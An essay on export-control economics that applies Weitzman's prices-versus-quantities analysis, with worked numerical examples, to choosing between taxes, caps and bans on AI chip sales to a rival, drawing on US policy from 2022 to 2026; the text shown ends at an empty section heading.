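# Taxing or capping AI compute exports when the harm from a rival's AI is uncertain

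## AI chips as something a government can tax, cap or ban

Compute is the processing power that trains and runs artificial intelligence (AI). It comes from specialised chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs). Engineers first built GPUs to draw images, but they suit AI because they can do many calculations at once, and AI models work mainly by multiplying large tables of numbers. Some developers own their chips, but most rent time on chips in a cloud company's data centre. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of its best AI chips to China, for fear of what a rival with more compute could do. Over the next three years it refused some sales outright, drew up limits for individual countries, and then reportedly agreed to allow some sales in return for a share of the revenue. These policies are, in effect, a ban, a cap and a tax. Economists have a theory of how to choose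 among the three when the regulator is unsure of the facts. It has been used most in environmental policy, but little of it is specific to pollution.

### Why chips and not ideas

The three technical inputs to an AI system are data, algorithms and compute. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argue in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that compute is the easiest of these for a government to control. Larger training runs also reliably produced more capable models, so developers kept paying for more compute. The compute behind notable AI systems doubled about every six months for thirteen years, growing by a factor of about 350 million. Running the models for users takes additional compute.

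Sastry and colleagues argue that four properties make AI chips governable. Large installations are detectable, because a cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling, and satellites can photograph the building that houses it. Chips are excludable, because whoever holds one can cut off everyone else's access, and while one user occupies it no other user can. They are also quantifiable, since regulators can count them and measure their performance. Finally, very few firms make them. Taiwan's TSMC produces the large majority of the most advanced chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds, and Nvidia had over 90 percent of the market for designing data-centre GPUs when Sastry and colleagues wrote.

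Data and algorithms are harder to control than chips. Once somebody publishes an algorithm, anyone can copy it for almost nothing and no government can recall it. In the 1970s the American government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption method. Skilled people matter too, but civil liberties rightly limit how far a government can control them, and nobody has a good way to measure talent.

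A tax and a cap on AI chip exports both need a unit that regulators can count. The number of chips is a flawed unit because chips keep getting better. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) found that the speed of Nvidia's data-centre chips at 16-bit arithmetic, a common format in AI work, doubled every 1.43 years. At that pace, a fixed annual limit on the number of chips would let through twice as much compute every seventeen months. Regulators have therefore tended to count processing performance, and a careful tax would have to do the same.

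Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) questions how much control chips give a government, arguing that better algorithms now substitute for hardware. It cites the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which released highly competitive models despite the controls. It also grants that the controls limit Chinese companies' compute, so the disagreement is over how much that limit matters. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the American controls depend on verifying who uses a chip after the sale, noticing diversion through third countries, and stopping restricted buyers from renting chips they may not buy, but the controls themselves provide no way to do any of these. Smuggling and rental weaken a tax as well as a cap. Sastry and colleagues add that specialised military systems may need little compute, in which case chip controls would do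 little about them.

### A cost that falls outside the sale

When an American company sells a chip to a Chinese one, both expect to gain. If the chip later helps a rival's armed forces, the loss falls on people who had no part in the sale. Economists call this an externality, and the usual example is a factory whose smoke drifts over its neighbours. Neither company has a commercial reason to count the military loss, so they will trade more chips than the exporting country would choose if it counted all the gains and losses.

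The US government fears several kinds of harm from a rival's AI. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that licenses sensitive exports, announced the first controls in *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022). It cited weapons of mass destruction, faster and more accurate military decisions, autonomous military systems, and the surveillance of China's own citizens. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) added offensive cyber operations, and treated leadership in AI as a matter of economic strength as well as security. The same chips that let a rival's companies take markets from American ones could also help its armed forces and intelligence services.

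The cyber harm at least has a documented case. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes a September 2025 espionage campaign against roughly thirty organisations, which the American developer Anthropic attributed with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The operators left an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work to Anthropic's own AI agent. The episode is therefore evidence of what a rival can do with capable AI, but it doesn't show how much an exported chip would add.

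Exporting chips can reduce a government's bargaining power, because it can trade away a restriction in a negotiation only if it still has one. Miller Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) describes how the Bureau, during trade talks with China in the autumn of 2025, suspended a rule that would have extended its blacklist to majority-owned subsidiaries. Similarly, chips already delivered can't be offered as a concession, and a rival with plenty of its own has less reason to offer anything in return for more.

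These harms have no market price, which is a large part of the difficulty. But a government that permits some sales and refuses others puts a rough value on the harms, whether or not it states that value.

### Two lines on a diagram

The diagram for this problem has the number of chips exported in a year on the horizontal axis and dollars per chip on the vertical axis. The marginal value line shows what one more exported chip is worth to the exporting side, before counting any harm. It slopes down because the buyers willing to pay most buy first, and the seller has to cut its price to sell more. The marginal harm line shows the expected loss to the exporting country and its allies from one more chip reaching the rival. "Expected" means weighted by probability, so a one-in-a-thousand chance of a $5 million loss counts as $5,000. The diagram shows this line rising, which assumes that each addition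 to the rival's compute does more damage than the one before. Whether it rises, and how steeply, are empirical questions.

In an invented example, the first chip exported is worth $10,000 to the exporting country, and that value falls by $1,000 with every further 100,000 chips. The first chip does $2,000 of expected harm, which rises by $1,000 with every further 100,000. Value and harm are equal at 400,000 chips, where both are $6,000. Each chip before that point is worth more than the harm it is expected to do, and each chip after it is worth less. Stopping there leaves the exporting country $1.6 billion better off than selling nothing, which is the area of the triangle between the value and harm lines on a graph.

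Without government intervention, the seller keeps selling chips until one more would earn it nothing. That happens at a million chips, where the marginal harm is $12,000 per chip. The last 600,000 chips do $3.6 billion more harm than they are worth, and the country ends up $2 billion worse off than if it had sold none.

A tax is a charge per chip, or per dollar of sales, that lets buyers and sellers decide how many chips are sold. If the tax is $6,000 a chip, the seller stops at 400,000 chips because the next one would earn less than the tax. A cap is a limit on the number of chips, or on the total compute, that may be sold. A cap of 400,000 chips stops sales at the same point. On the diagram, the tax is a horizontal line and the cap is a vertical one, and both pass through the point where the other two lines cross. A government that knows those other two lines and can enforce its decision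 gets the same exports and the same harm from a tax or a cap.

A government may raise less money from a cap than from a tax. The tax brings in $2.4 billion, which a cap with free licences would leave with the sellers. The government could instead auction the licences, and competing firms would bid the price of a licence up towards $6,000. The choice matters a good deal to companies and finance ministries, but it affects who in the exporting country gets the money, not how many chips the rival receives.

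A ban is a cap of zero for a given kind of chip, buyer or country. In the example, a ban loses $1.6 billion. It would be the right policy if even the first chip did more than $10,000 of harm, because the lines would never cross.

### From refusal to revenue share

Between 2022 and August 2025, the United States used a tax, a cap and a ban on AI chip exports, though none in textbook form. The rules of 7 October 2022 were formally a licensing requirement. They put certain advanced chips on the Bureau's control list and required a licence for goods bound for Chinese supercomputers. But a licensing requirement amounts to a ban when officials presume they will refuse the licence, and by January 2025 the Bureau was describing a "presumption of denial" as its established policy for countries under an American arms embargo, including China.

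This ban applied only to chips above a performance threshold. Nvidia designed a weaker chip, the H20, for the Chinese market, and the Commerce Secretary approved the idea in December 2023 (Gresser, 2025, *‘Export control’ decisions ought to be made on ‘national security’ grounds*). Weaker chips could thus be traded untaxed while more powerful ones were banned.

The AI Diffusion Rule, which the outgoing Biden administration released on 13 January 2025, introduced caps on AI chip exports. Eighteen allies and partners could buy freely. For most other countries, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025) said that officials would presume approval of each licence until a country had used up its allocation, and refuse applications after that. The White House gave the cap as roughly 50,000 advanced GPUs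 per country, or 100,000 for governments that signed an agreement aligning their export controls and security with America's. The legal limit was an amount of processing performance. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* gives it as 790 million units of "total processing performance", the Bureau's measure, or about 15,800 units for each of 50,000 chips.

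The cap had large exceptions. Orders of up to about 1,700 GPUs needed no licence and did not count toward it. A company that met the security standards could apply for its own allowance of up to 320,000 GPUs over two years, and the most trusted American and allied firms could place up to 7 percent of their worldwide AI capacity in any one capped country. China, the rival, still faced a ban, in the form of a presumption of denial at any quantity. The caps applied to third countries, where the worry was that chips would be diverted and that the largest training sites would be built abroad.

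Nobody ever had to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule's compute caps, so the largest such scheme any government has written left no record of how caps perform. On 13 May 2025, two days before the main compliance date, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) told enforcement officials to ignore the rule, on the grounds that it would have stifled innovation and offended dozens of countries by making them second-tier. This withdrawal was informal, and a decision by Congress's audit office, GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), found the rule still legally in effect a year later. *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (Gayed, 2026) reports that the formal repeal came only towards the end of 2026.

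The Trump administration blocked sales of the previously unrestricted H20 chip to China in mid-April 2025, then replaced the ban within months with something like a tax. In August the BBC reported that Nvidia and AMD had agreed to pay the government 15 percent of their Chinese revenues in return for export licences. A similar arrangement for the stronger H200 followed in January 2026, with the government taking 25 percent, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026).

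Gresser, a former American trade official, objects to the 15 percent deal because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and it was unclear whether these payments were a tax, a donation or something else. Gresser also argues that a government that earns money from approvals has a reason to approve harmful sales and to delay harmless ones until the seller pays. These are serious objections to the deal, and the constitutional one could apply to any American tax on chip exports. The objection about incentives would also apply to a cap with auctioned licences.

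Another weakness of the 15 percent share as a tool against harm is that it depends on a chip's price. In the example above, it would equal the correct $6,000 only for a chip that sold for $40,000. The government would collect less on a cheaper chip that did the same damage.

Gresser also writes that the officials who decide on licences must judge whether a limit would slow a potential adversary down, push it into making its own technology, or both. They must also judge how the lost revenue would affect American research and future products. These two judgements correspond roughly to the two lines on the diagram. In the 2023 fiscal year the Bureau, with about 600 staff, decided nearly 38,000 licence applications across every controlled technology. Gresser writes that its officials rarely have all the information they would like.

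A tax of $6,000 and a cap of 400,000 chips are equivalent only if the government knows where the curves cross. In practice, it has to set the tax or the cap before it knows where the curves are, and it may never find out. Which of the two leads to a smaller error under that uncertainty?

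## Why a tax and a cap differ once demand is uncertain

Whether a tax or a cap works better depends on whether marginal harm rises faster or slower than marginal value falls. The economist Martin Weitzman showed this in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) for almost any good a central authority might want to control, from pure water to military aircraft. Weitzman wrote that economists tended to prefer prices and other people tended to prefer direct limits, and that neither preference had much general support. He argued that a government needs the same facts to set the right price as to set the right quantity, contrary to a popular argument that prices require less information.

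Suppose a new product makes chips worth $4,000 more to Chinese buyers than officials had assumed. A cap keeps exports the same, so the price of a chip rises, whereas a fixed tax lets exports rise. The extra exports are beneficial if they are worth more than the harm they do.

### The derivation

Let q be the number of chips exported. The marginal value of a chip is a − bq + u, where a is the expected value of the first chip and b is how much the value falls with each further chip. The demand shock u is a change in what chips are worth to buyers that the government could not foresee when it set the rule. It averages zero and has variance s². Marginal harm is c + dq, so it rises by d with each further chip. Weitzman wrote about a desirable good that costs something to produce. For a harmful export, marginal value takes the place of Weitzman's cost curve and marginal harm takes the place of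 the benefit curve.

A government choosing a cap does not yet know u, so it picks the quantity at which expected marginal value equals marginal harm:

a − bq\* = c + dq\*, which gives q\* = (a − c) / (b + d).

Under a tax of t, the seller stops where a − bq + u = t. The best tax is the height at which the two expected lines cross, t\* = a − bq\*. Putting that into the seller's condition gives

q = q\* + u/b.

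On average, then, the tax allows the same exports as the cap, but a shock of u moves them by u/b.

Take a positive shock. The tax lets through u/b more chips than the cap does. The first of these extra chips is worth u more than the harm it does, because value and harm were equal at q\* before the shock. Over the extra chips, value falls by u and harm rises by du/b. The last one therefore does du/b more harm than it is worth. Since the lines are straight, the average net gain per extra chip is halfway between u and −du/b. Multiplying that average by the number of extra chips gives u²(b − d) / 2b². A negative shock gives the same expression, because the tax then holds back chips that the cap would have let through. Averaging over all the possible shocks turns u² into s²:

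**Expected advantage of the tax over the cap = s²(b − d) / 2b²**

The tax is better if b is larger than d, meaning that value falls faster than harm rises, and the cap is better if d is larger. The variance s² affects the size of the difference between the two but not which is better, and doubling the shock makes the difference four times as large. The formula divides by b² because exports vary more when demand is flatter. Neither a nor c appears in it, so a higher level of harm is a reason to allow fewer chips but does not by itself favour a cap.

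The expression has two parts. The tax gains s²/2b because exports rise when chips are worth more and fall when they are worth less. It loses ds²/2b² because swings in exports add to expected harm if each additional unit of exports does more harm than the last.

### An example with two kinds of harm

In this example, q is the number of chips in hundreds of thousands, and value and harm are in thousands of dollars per chip. Marginal value is 30 − 2q, plus a shock that is equally likely to be +4 or −4. Before the shock, the first chip is worth about $30,000, and the value falls by $2,000 with every further 100,000 chips. Marginal harm is 15 + q in the "flat" case, where it rises slowly, and 4q in the "steep" case.

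The expected lines cross at the same point in both cases, so the best cap is 500,000 chips and the best tax is $20,000. With the tax, the seller exports 700,000 chips if demand is strong and 300,000 if it is weak.

If demand is strong, the tax lets through 200,000 chips that the cap would block. The first is worth $24,000 and the last $20,000, for an average of $22,000. Under flat harm they do an average of $21,000 of damage each, so exporting them gains $200 million. Under steep harm the average damage is $24,000, so exporting them loses $400 million. If demand is weak, the tax holds back 200,000 chips that the cap would allow, worth $18,000 on average. Each would have done $19,000 of damage under flat harm and $16,000 under steep harm, so holding them back also gains $200 million in the first case and loses $400 million in the second.

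Neither instrument gets exports exactly right. The table compares each with what a government would choose if it knew the shock in advance.

| Harm | Demand | Best exports | Exports under the tax | Loss from the cap | Loss from the tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | Strong | 633,000 | 700,000 | $267 million | $67 million |
| Flat | Weak | 367,000 | 300,000 | $267 million | $67 million |
| Steep | Strong | 567,000 | 700,000 | $133 million | $533 million |
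| Steep | Weak | 433,000 | 300,000 | $133 million | $533 million |

The cap always responds too little, and the tax always responds too much. Under flat harm the tax's overreaction is the smaller mistake.

These sums are small compared with the cost of setting the tax or cap at the wrong level. The best cap leaves the exporting country $3.75 billion better off than a ban under flat harm and $7.5 billion better off under steep harm, so the choice of instrument is worth about 5 percent of that gain in either case. A cap set 200,000 chips too high costs three times as much as choosing the wrong instrument. With no restriction, the seller would export about 1.5 million chips and leave the country worse off than a ban would, by roughly $11 billion under flat harm or $23 billion under steep harm.

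### Flat demand, steep demand and sudden harm

Taxes become dangerous when demand is nearly flat. Suppose marginal value falls by only $1,000 per 100,000 chips instead of $2,000, and the lines still cross at 500,000 chips and $20,000. Under the tax, the same shock now moves exports to 100,000 or 900,000 chips. With steep harm, the tax does $2.4 billion worse than the cap, six times the earlier figure. Demand might be this flat if Chinese buyers had a close substitute at a similar price, since many would then switch suppliers after a small change in the price of American chips.

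When demand is very steep, a tax and a cap have nearly the same effect. If marginal value fell by $20,000 per 100,000 chips, the tax would let through between 480,000 and 520,000 chips, and the tax and the cap would differ by less than $40 million under either kind of harm. Weitzman thought that in such cases other considerations, such as politics or ease of enforcement, should decide which to use.

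For a given slope of harm, the tax's advantage over the cap is largest when value falls twice as fast as harm rises. The flat-harm example is at that point, so no other slope of demand could raise the tax's advantage above $200 million. But there is no limit on how much worse than a cap a tax can do. Weitzman noted this asymmetry and suspected that planners unsure of both slopes would often choose quantities, to avoid very bad mistakes. The exception is when every chip does the same damage. A tax equal to that damage then gives the right level of exports whatever happens to demand.

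Setting a quantity is safer than setting a price when a small error in the quantity would do great harm. Weitzman's example is an emergency rescue that needs a certain number of flights. Offering a price per flight would attract the airlines that could fly most cheaply, but it might bring too few flights, which would be disastrous, or more than the rescue could use. It is better to order the number needed, even if the airlines chosen are not the cheapest.

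Weitzman also suggested that, with military strength, harm might change very quickly around "the level of defence which just neutralizes an opponent's offence", or around the level of offence that just overcomes a defence. If exported chips could carry a rival past such a point, the harm line would be nearly vertical there, and a tax that let exports swing across it would be a bad idea. Weitzman made this remark in passing and gave no evidence for it, and AI compute may not have such a threshold.

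### How far the assumptions hold

The formula is exact for straight lines. Weitzman used it as an approximation for curves, assuming shocks small enough that the curves are nearly straight over the relevant range. The formula also requires that the shock raise or lower the whole value line without tilting it. Adar and Griffin (1976), in *Uncertainty and the Choice of Pollution Control Instruments*, derived the same formula for pollution and then tried a shock that multiplies the line instead.

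In the chip example, that would mean strong demand makes every chip worth 20 percent more and weak demand makes it worth 20 percent less. The best tax falls slightly, to about $19,500 under flat harm and $18,900 under steep harm. It then beats the cap by $203 million under flat harm and loses to it by $395 million under steep harm, so this assumption makes very little difference here.

Uncertainty about how strongly the seller will respond to a tax matters more, and it favours the cap. Suppose the response to each dollar of tax is equally likely to be either 0.5 or 1.5 times what officials expect. By Weitzman's formula for this case, the tax's advantage under flat harm shrinks to $150 million and its disadvantage under steep harm grows to $600 million. Chavez and Stranlund (2008), in *A Note on Emissions Taxes and Incomplete Information*, modelled this uncertainty slightly differently and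 found that it also changes the best tax, generally pushing it above expected marginal harm when that harm is rising.

The formula also assumes that the tax or cap is neither very tight nor very loose. Karp (2025), in *The role of information and market concentration in regulation*, points out that a generous cap stops binding when demand is weak, and that a very high tax can stop sales altogether. The formula doesn't apply in either case, and a government considering a ban is already at one of these extremes. In the example, a shock of $12,000 would be enough to make the formula fail, because it would put exports below zero in the weak state.

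Shocks to chip demand may well be that large. According to EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026), by late October 2026 a Chinese quote for a server with eight Nvidia H200 chips was roughly triple its level a year earlier. This was an asking price, not a sale, and scarce deliveries could have raised it even if demand had not changed.

The choice between a tax and a cap also matters only if the government keeps the rule for some time after it learns about the shock. Weitzman noted that if officials could adjust either one continually, and sellers responded at once, it would not matter which they used. The theory also doesn't explain why a government should limit itself to a single price or a single quantity. Kang (2026), in *Prices vs. Quantities*, says the approach best fits a regulator with plenty of information and few instruments, whereas many regulators have little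 information and plenty of instruments. In the example, a charge that rose along with the harm line would do better than both the tax and the cap.

The worst-fitting assumption is that price determines how many chips buyers get. *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) reported in July that more Chinese companies had American licences but that deliveries were still negligible, while both Washington and Beijing scrutinised the trade. When chips did arrive, they came under import licences that Beijing granted case by case. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) put each buyer's American allowance at up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland. EconoTimes reported that an estimated 600,000 chips were sitting in Hong Kong by mid-November.

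For much of 2026, Beijing was limiting the flow of chips into mainland China. When another government's limit binds, a modest American tax raises money without changing how many chips get through, and an American cap has no effect unless it is lower than that limit. Weitzman's comparison of taxes and caps would become relevant again if Beijing relaxed its limit.

### One large seller and a few large buyers

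Nvidia dominates the supply of AI chips, and a dominant seller need not pass on the full amount of a tax. Suppose the first chip would sell for $30,000 more than it costs to make, and the price falls by $1,000 for every 100,000 chips sold. A single seller has to cut its price on every chip to sell more, so its earnings from the next chip fall twice as fast as the price. That gives the value line in the example, 30 − 2q. Without a tax, the seller exports 1.5 million chips at $15,000 above production cost. With a tax of $20,000 per chip, it exports 500,000 at $25,000 above production cost. Buyers pay $10,000 more per chip, so the seller absorbs half the tax.

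The share of a tax that a seller passes on to buyers depends on the shape of demand. In *Pass-through*, Weyl and Fabinger (2009) contrast straight-line demand with demand that falls by the same percentage for each 1% rise in price. In the second case, a monopolist raises its price by more than the tax. They found little evidence on which case is more common, and put the odds at roughly 70 to 30 that the seller absorbs part of the tax.

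Absorption doesn't overturn Weitzman's result if the exporting government counts only its own side's earnings, because the seller then compares the tax with the same value line the government cares about. But an official could easily measure the wrong slope. Taking b from the $1,000 fall in price would give half the true figure of $2,000. If harm rose by $1,500 per 100,000 chips, an official who made this mistake would choose a cap when a tax was better.

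The case for a tax over a cap would be weaker if sellers competed. If each could make chips at the same constant cost, they would undercut one another until the price equaled that cost plus the tax. A $4,000 shock would then move exports by 400,000 chips instead of 200,000, and the tax would have to be $25,000 to keep average exports at 500,000. The exporting side would earn $12.5 billion on average under either instrument, but the wider swings under the tax would add $800 million of expected harm even in the flat case. Trade economists began studying a version of this problem soon after Weitzman, in papers such as Fishelson and Flatters's *The (non)equivalence of optimal tariffs and quotas under uncertainty* (1975).

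Most research on market power and pollution also counts the buyers' gains, because the buyers usually live in the country that is regulating. By that measure, a dominant firm produces too little even before any tax. *Weitzman revisited* (Heuson 2008) found that a regulator who ignores this and applies Weitzman's rule unchanged may choose the wrong instrument, and that the risk increases with market power.

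Mansur (2013), in *Prices vs. Quantities*, simulated the wholesale electricity market of Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Maryland. In the simulation, the loss from imperfect competition was about 7 percent greater under a pollution tax than under tradable permits. This finding would be more relevant to chip sales to allies, whose gains the American government might count, than to sales to a rival.

Having only a few buyers mainly affects how a cap should work. A government can set one total or give each buyer a fixed allowance, like the 100,000 H200s that James describes. Suppose the steep-harm example has four equal buyers, each with an independent shock of $4,000. A tax lets the seller send more chips to the buyers who currently value them most, and the four shocks partly cancel out in the total. By Weitzman's formula for several producers, the tax would beat fixed allowances by $200 million.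 A single overall cap would also let the seller send more chips to those buyers, and it would beat the tax by $100 million.

Auctioning licences to so few buyers would create a different problem, because Karp shows that each bidder keeps the price down by asking for fewer licences than it wants. Buyers can't lower a fixed tax this way. If the example's value line described what four equal bidders would pay for licences, Karp's formula would put the price at $15,000 instead of $20,000. Most of that discount would go from the treasury to companies at home if the bidders were domestic, but with Chinese bidders the exporting side would lose $2.5 billion.

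### A percentage instead of a fixed sum

The American government collected its 25 percent charge on H200 sales to China by having the chips pass through the United States, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). The article also reported in November 2026 that Nvidia would stop the sales.

For a dominant seller, the effect of a percentage charge depends heavily on what a chip costs to make. If the government takes a share r of revenue, the seller keeps exporting until the 1 − r it keeps of the extra revenue from one more chip no longer covers the production cost k. The charge therefore restricts exports as much as a fixed tax of kr / (1 − r) per chip.

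If the chips in the example cost $5,000 each to make, a 25 percent charge acts like a fixed tax of only $1,667 per chip, and exports fall from 1.5 million to about 1.4 million. The drop is small because the seller has a large profit margin and still keeps most of it. To bring exports down to 500,000, the government would have to take 80 percent.

A percentage charge raises more money than a per-chip tax at the same level of sales. At 500,000 chips, the 80 percent charge raises $12 billion and leaves the seller $500 million in profit, while the $20,000 tax raises $10 billion and leaves $2.5 billion. The extra $2 billion in revenue comes out of the seller's profit. *Unit Versus Ad Valorem Taxes* sets this out as a general result for monopolies.

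If competing firms have to decide how much to produce before they know the price, a government can't switch between an ad valorem tax (a percentage of the price) and a specific tax (a fixed amount per unit) and keep both output and revenue the same in every outcome. Goerke, Herzberg and Upmann (2012) showed this in *Failure of Ad Valorem and Specific Tax Equivalence under Uncertainty*, contrary to the usual view that the two taxes are equivalent when firms compete.

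Under a percentage charge, exports in the example still swing between 300,000 and 700,000 chips, because the seller's stopping point depends on the cost of a chip, which has not changed. The government collects more per chip when prices are high ($25,600 when demand is strong and $22,400 when it is weak), but this does not steady exports.

The relevant cost is what the seller gives up by exporting. If chips are scarce and an American customer would have paid $30,000 for one, a 25 percent charge works like a fixed tax of $10,000, because the seller must charge $40,000 abroad to keep $30,000. The same percentage therefore restrains exports much more in a shortage than when the seller has spare capacity, even if the harm from each chip is the same.

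## Which kinds of doubt about the harm affect the choice

The examples so far treated the harm line as known and let only demand vary. With AI chips, the harm is probably harder to estimate than demand, because sales are recorded but nobody can observe what one more chip adds to a rival's armed forces. In Weitzman's analysis, doubt about the harm is no reason to prefer a firm limit to a tax unless the harm tends to change along with demand.

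### Doubt about the harm alone

Suppose officials know the demand for chips exactly, but each chip in the flat-harm example is equally likely to do $6,000 more or $6,000 less damage than they expect. The best number of exports is 300,000 if the harm is high and 700,000 if it is low. A cap of 500,000 chips and a tax of $20,000 both lead to 500,000 exports in either case, because the seller responds to the tax and to what buyers will pay, not to damage done later. Both policies therefore fall $600 million short of what a fully informed government could achieve.

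Adar and Griffin showed that taxes, direct limits and auctioned permits for pollution all do equally badly if only the damage is uncertain. When demand is uncertain too, doubt about the harm still doesn't affect the choice, as long as surprises in demand and in harm are independent. A tax lets more chips through when demand is strong, but those extra chips are as likely to do less harm than expected as more.

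Doubt about how steeply harm rises affects the choice only through the average slope. Compared with the cap, the tax is $200 million better if harm is flat and $400 million worse if it is steep. If officials think the two cases are equally likely, the cap is therefore better by $100 million on average. They would prefer the tax only if they put the chance of flat harm above two-thirds.

Doubt about the harm does change how strict the policy should be. Adar and Griffin conclude that a government that cares about the average result should set the tax or cap by the expected harm from one more chip, which can be far from the most likely figure. Suppose officials think the first chip will most likely do $11,000 of harm but see a 10 percent chance that it will do $51,000. The average is $15,000, as in the flat-harm example, so the best cap is 500,000 chips and the best tax is $20,000. If they planned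 on the most likely figure, they would allow 633,000 chips or charge about $17,300. If new intelligence raised the chance of the $51,000 harm to 20 percent, the best cap would fall to 367,000 chips and the best tax would rise to about $22,700.

Pizer (1996) found a similar effect for climate policy in *Optimal Choice of Policy Instrument and Stringency Under Uncertainty*, calculating that allowing for uncertainty called for deeper emission cuts than planning on a single set of central estimates. A government especially averse to bad outcomes would be stricter still. But if it knew the demand for compute exports, it would have no reason to prefer a cap to a tax, because both would produce the same exports and harm.

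### When harm and demand rise together

The independence assumption is doubtful for AI chips. If China began a military build-up or a crash programme to develop frontier models, its buyers would pay more for chips because they had more powerful uses for them. Under a fixed tax, chip exports would then rise while each chip became more dangerous.

Let v be a harm shock that averages zero, so that marginal harm is c + dq + v. A demand shock of u still makes exports under the tax u/b higher than under the cap. Each of those extra chips now does v more harm than officials expected, which takes uv/b away from the tax's gain. The average of uv over all the possible outcomes is the covariance of the two shocks. It is positive if harm and demand tend to rise together, and negative if one tends to rise when the other falls. The formula becomes:

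**Expected advantage of the tax over the cap = s²(b − d) / 2b² − covariance / b**

Weitzman gave this extra term in a footnote. According to Stavins's *Correlated Uncertainty and Policy Instrument Choice* (1996), environmental economists still treated doubt about a policy's benefits as irrelevant to the choice of instrument for the next two decades.

In the flat-harm example, the extra chips exported under the tax when demand is strong are each worth an average of $1,000 more than the harm they do. If harm per chip also rises by $1,000 whenever demand rises by $4,000, and falls by $1,000 when demand falls by the same amount, the extra chips do as much harm as they are worth on average, and the tax's $200 million advantage over the cap disappears. If harm per chip rises and falls by $2,000 instead, the tax does $200 million worse than the cap.

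The table gives the tax's expected advantage over the cap for several sizes of harm shock. A minus sign means the cap is better.

| Change in harm per chip when demand is strong | Flat harm | Steep harm |
|---|---|---|
| $2,000 lower | $600 million | $0 |
| $1,000 lower | $400 million | −$200 million |
| No change | $200 million | −$400 million |
| $1,000 higher | $0 | −$600 million |
| $2,000 higher | −$200 million | −$800 million |

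A fairly weak link between harm and demand is enough to make the cap better than the tax. In the flat-harm example, the cap is better if harm rises by more than 25 cents for each unexpected dollar of value. Even if harm did not rise with exports at all, which is the best case for a tax, the cap would be better once that figure passed 50 cents. A $2,000 harm shock would still eliminate the tax's advantage under flat harm if it moved in the same direction as demand only three times in four.

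Demand can also rise for harmless reasons. If Chinese companies want more chips to run shopping assistants, the extra chips may do less damage than the average chip. A $1,000 fall in harm per chip would double the tax's advantage under flat harm, and a $2,000 fall would erase the cap's advantage under steep harm. But officials should be careful with this argument, because a data centre built to serve shoppers can later be used to train a military model.

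A shortage of Chinese-made chips would favour the tax more clearly. Demand for American chips would jump, but the rival's total compute would be lower than expected. If harm depends on that total, and each addition does more damage than the last, an extra American chip would do less harm than it would without the shortage. Under a tax, American chips would replace some of the missing Chinese ones. If shortages were the only surprise, and the lines were straight, the tax would do better than the cap whatever their slopes.

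Better algorithms probably have the opposite effect. If the same chip can train a more capable model, it is worth more to its buyer and may also do more harm, even if the buyer's intentions haven't changed.

Any of these causes could have contributed to the jump in Chinese server prices during 2026, so the jump alone is not evidence of a military programme.

### When nobody can state the odds

These calculations all need at least rough probabilities, but officials have no long record of AI races from which to estimate how often a surge in chip demand is military. Economists speak of severe uncertainty when no single probability distribution is justified.

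Hill (2024), in *Prices vs Quantities under Severe Uncertainty*, compares taxes and quantity limits using a worst-case rule. Officials list every probability distribution consistent with what they know. They judge each policy by its expected result under the distribution that is worst for it, and choose the policy whose worst expected result is least bad. If the list has only one distribution, the rule gives Weitzman's answer. If officials know the range of possible value and harm lines but not their probabilities, they judge each policy by the worst lines in that range.

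Hill wrote about carbon emissions. The cost of cutting emissions corresponds here to the value of the chips a country declines to sell. Hill proved that if officials know only the range of that value and how fast it can change, the best cap never does worse than the best tax, whatever officials believe about the harm.

In the chip example, suppose officials know that the value line slopes down and is never higher than 30 − 2q, and they take the flat-harm line as the worst case for harm. If value is as high as it can be, a $20,000 tax and a cap of 500,000 chips give the same exports and the same result, so the tax can't have a better worst case than the cap.

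However, the tax can leave the country worse off than the cap would. Perhaps the chips beyond the 500,000th are worth almost as much as the highest line allows, but those between the 100,000th and the 500,000th are worth only about $19,900 each. The tax would stop all 400,000 of those sales, even though those chips would do only $18,000 of harm each on average. The country would lose about $760 million compared with the cap. A different tax wouldn't help, because it would lead to the wrong quantity if the chips' value turned out to be as high as possible.

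In Hill's argument, the danger is that the tax may stop too many sales rather than too few. Something like this could happen with chips if buyers had a close Chinese substitute.

The size of the danger depends on how flat the value line might be. Hill's condition guarantees that the cap is strictly better than the tax in the worst case if officials can't rule out a slope below about $670 per 100,000 chips under flat harm, or about $1,330 under steep harm. If they can rule out slopes that low, the cap is still at least as good in the worst case, but it may not be better.

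Hill argued that climate policy is in this position because so little is known about the slope of costs. Hill contacted 14 of the 16 lead and coordinating authors for the relevant chapter in the latest report from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body. Five replied. Several warned against drawing strong conclusions about costs from the chapter's data, and only one thought there was a general assumption about how the slope behaves.

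Most real decisions fall between known odds and complete ignorance. Hill's more general result adds a term for ordinary risk, which works as in Weitzman's formula, to a term for doubt that probabilities can't capture. In the flat-harm example, ordinary risk favours the tax by $200 million. If officials know nothing about the slope of value except that it falls, the second term outweighs that advantage once average exports under the tax could be more than 200,000 chips below plan. A government with good sales data might be able to rule out a shortfall that large, and Hill's result would then no longer guarantee that the cap was better.

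### Not knowing which buyers are dangerous

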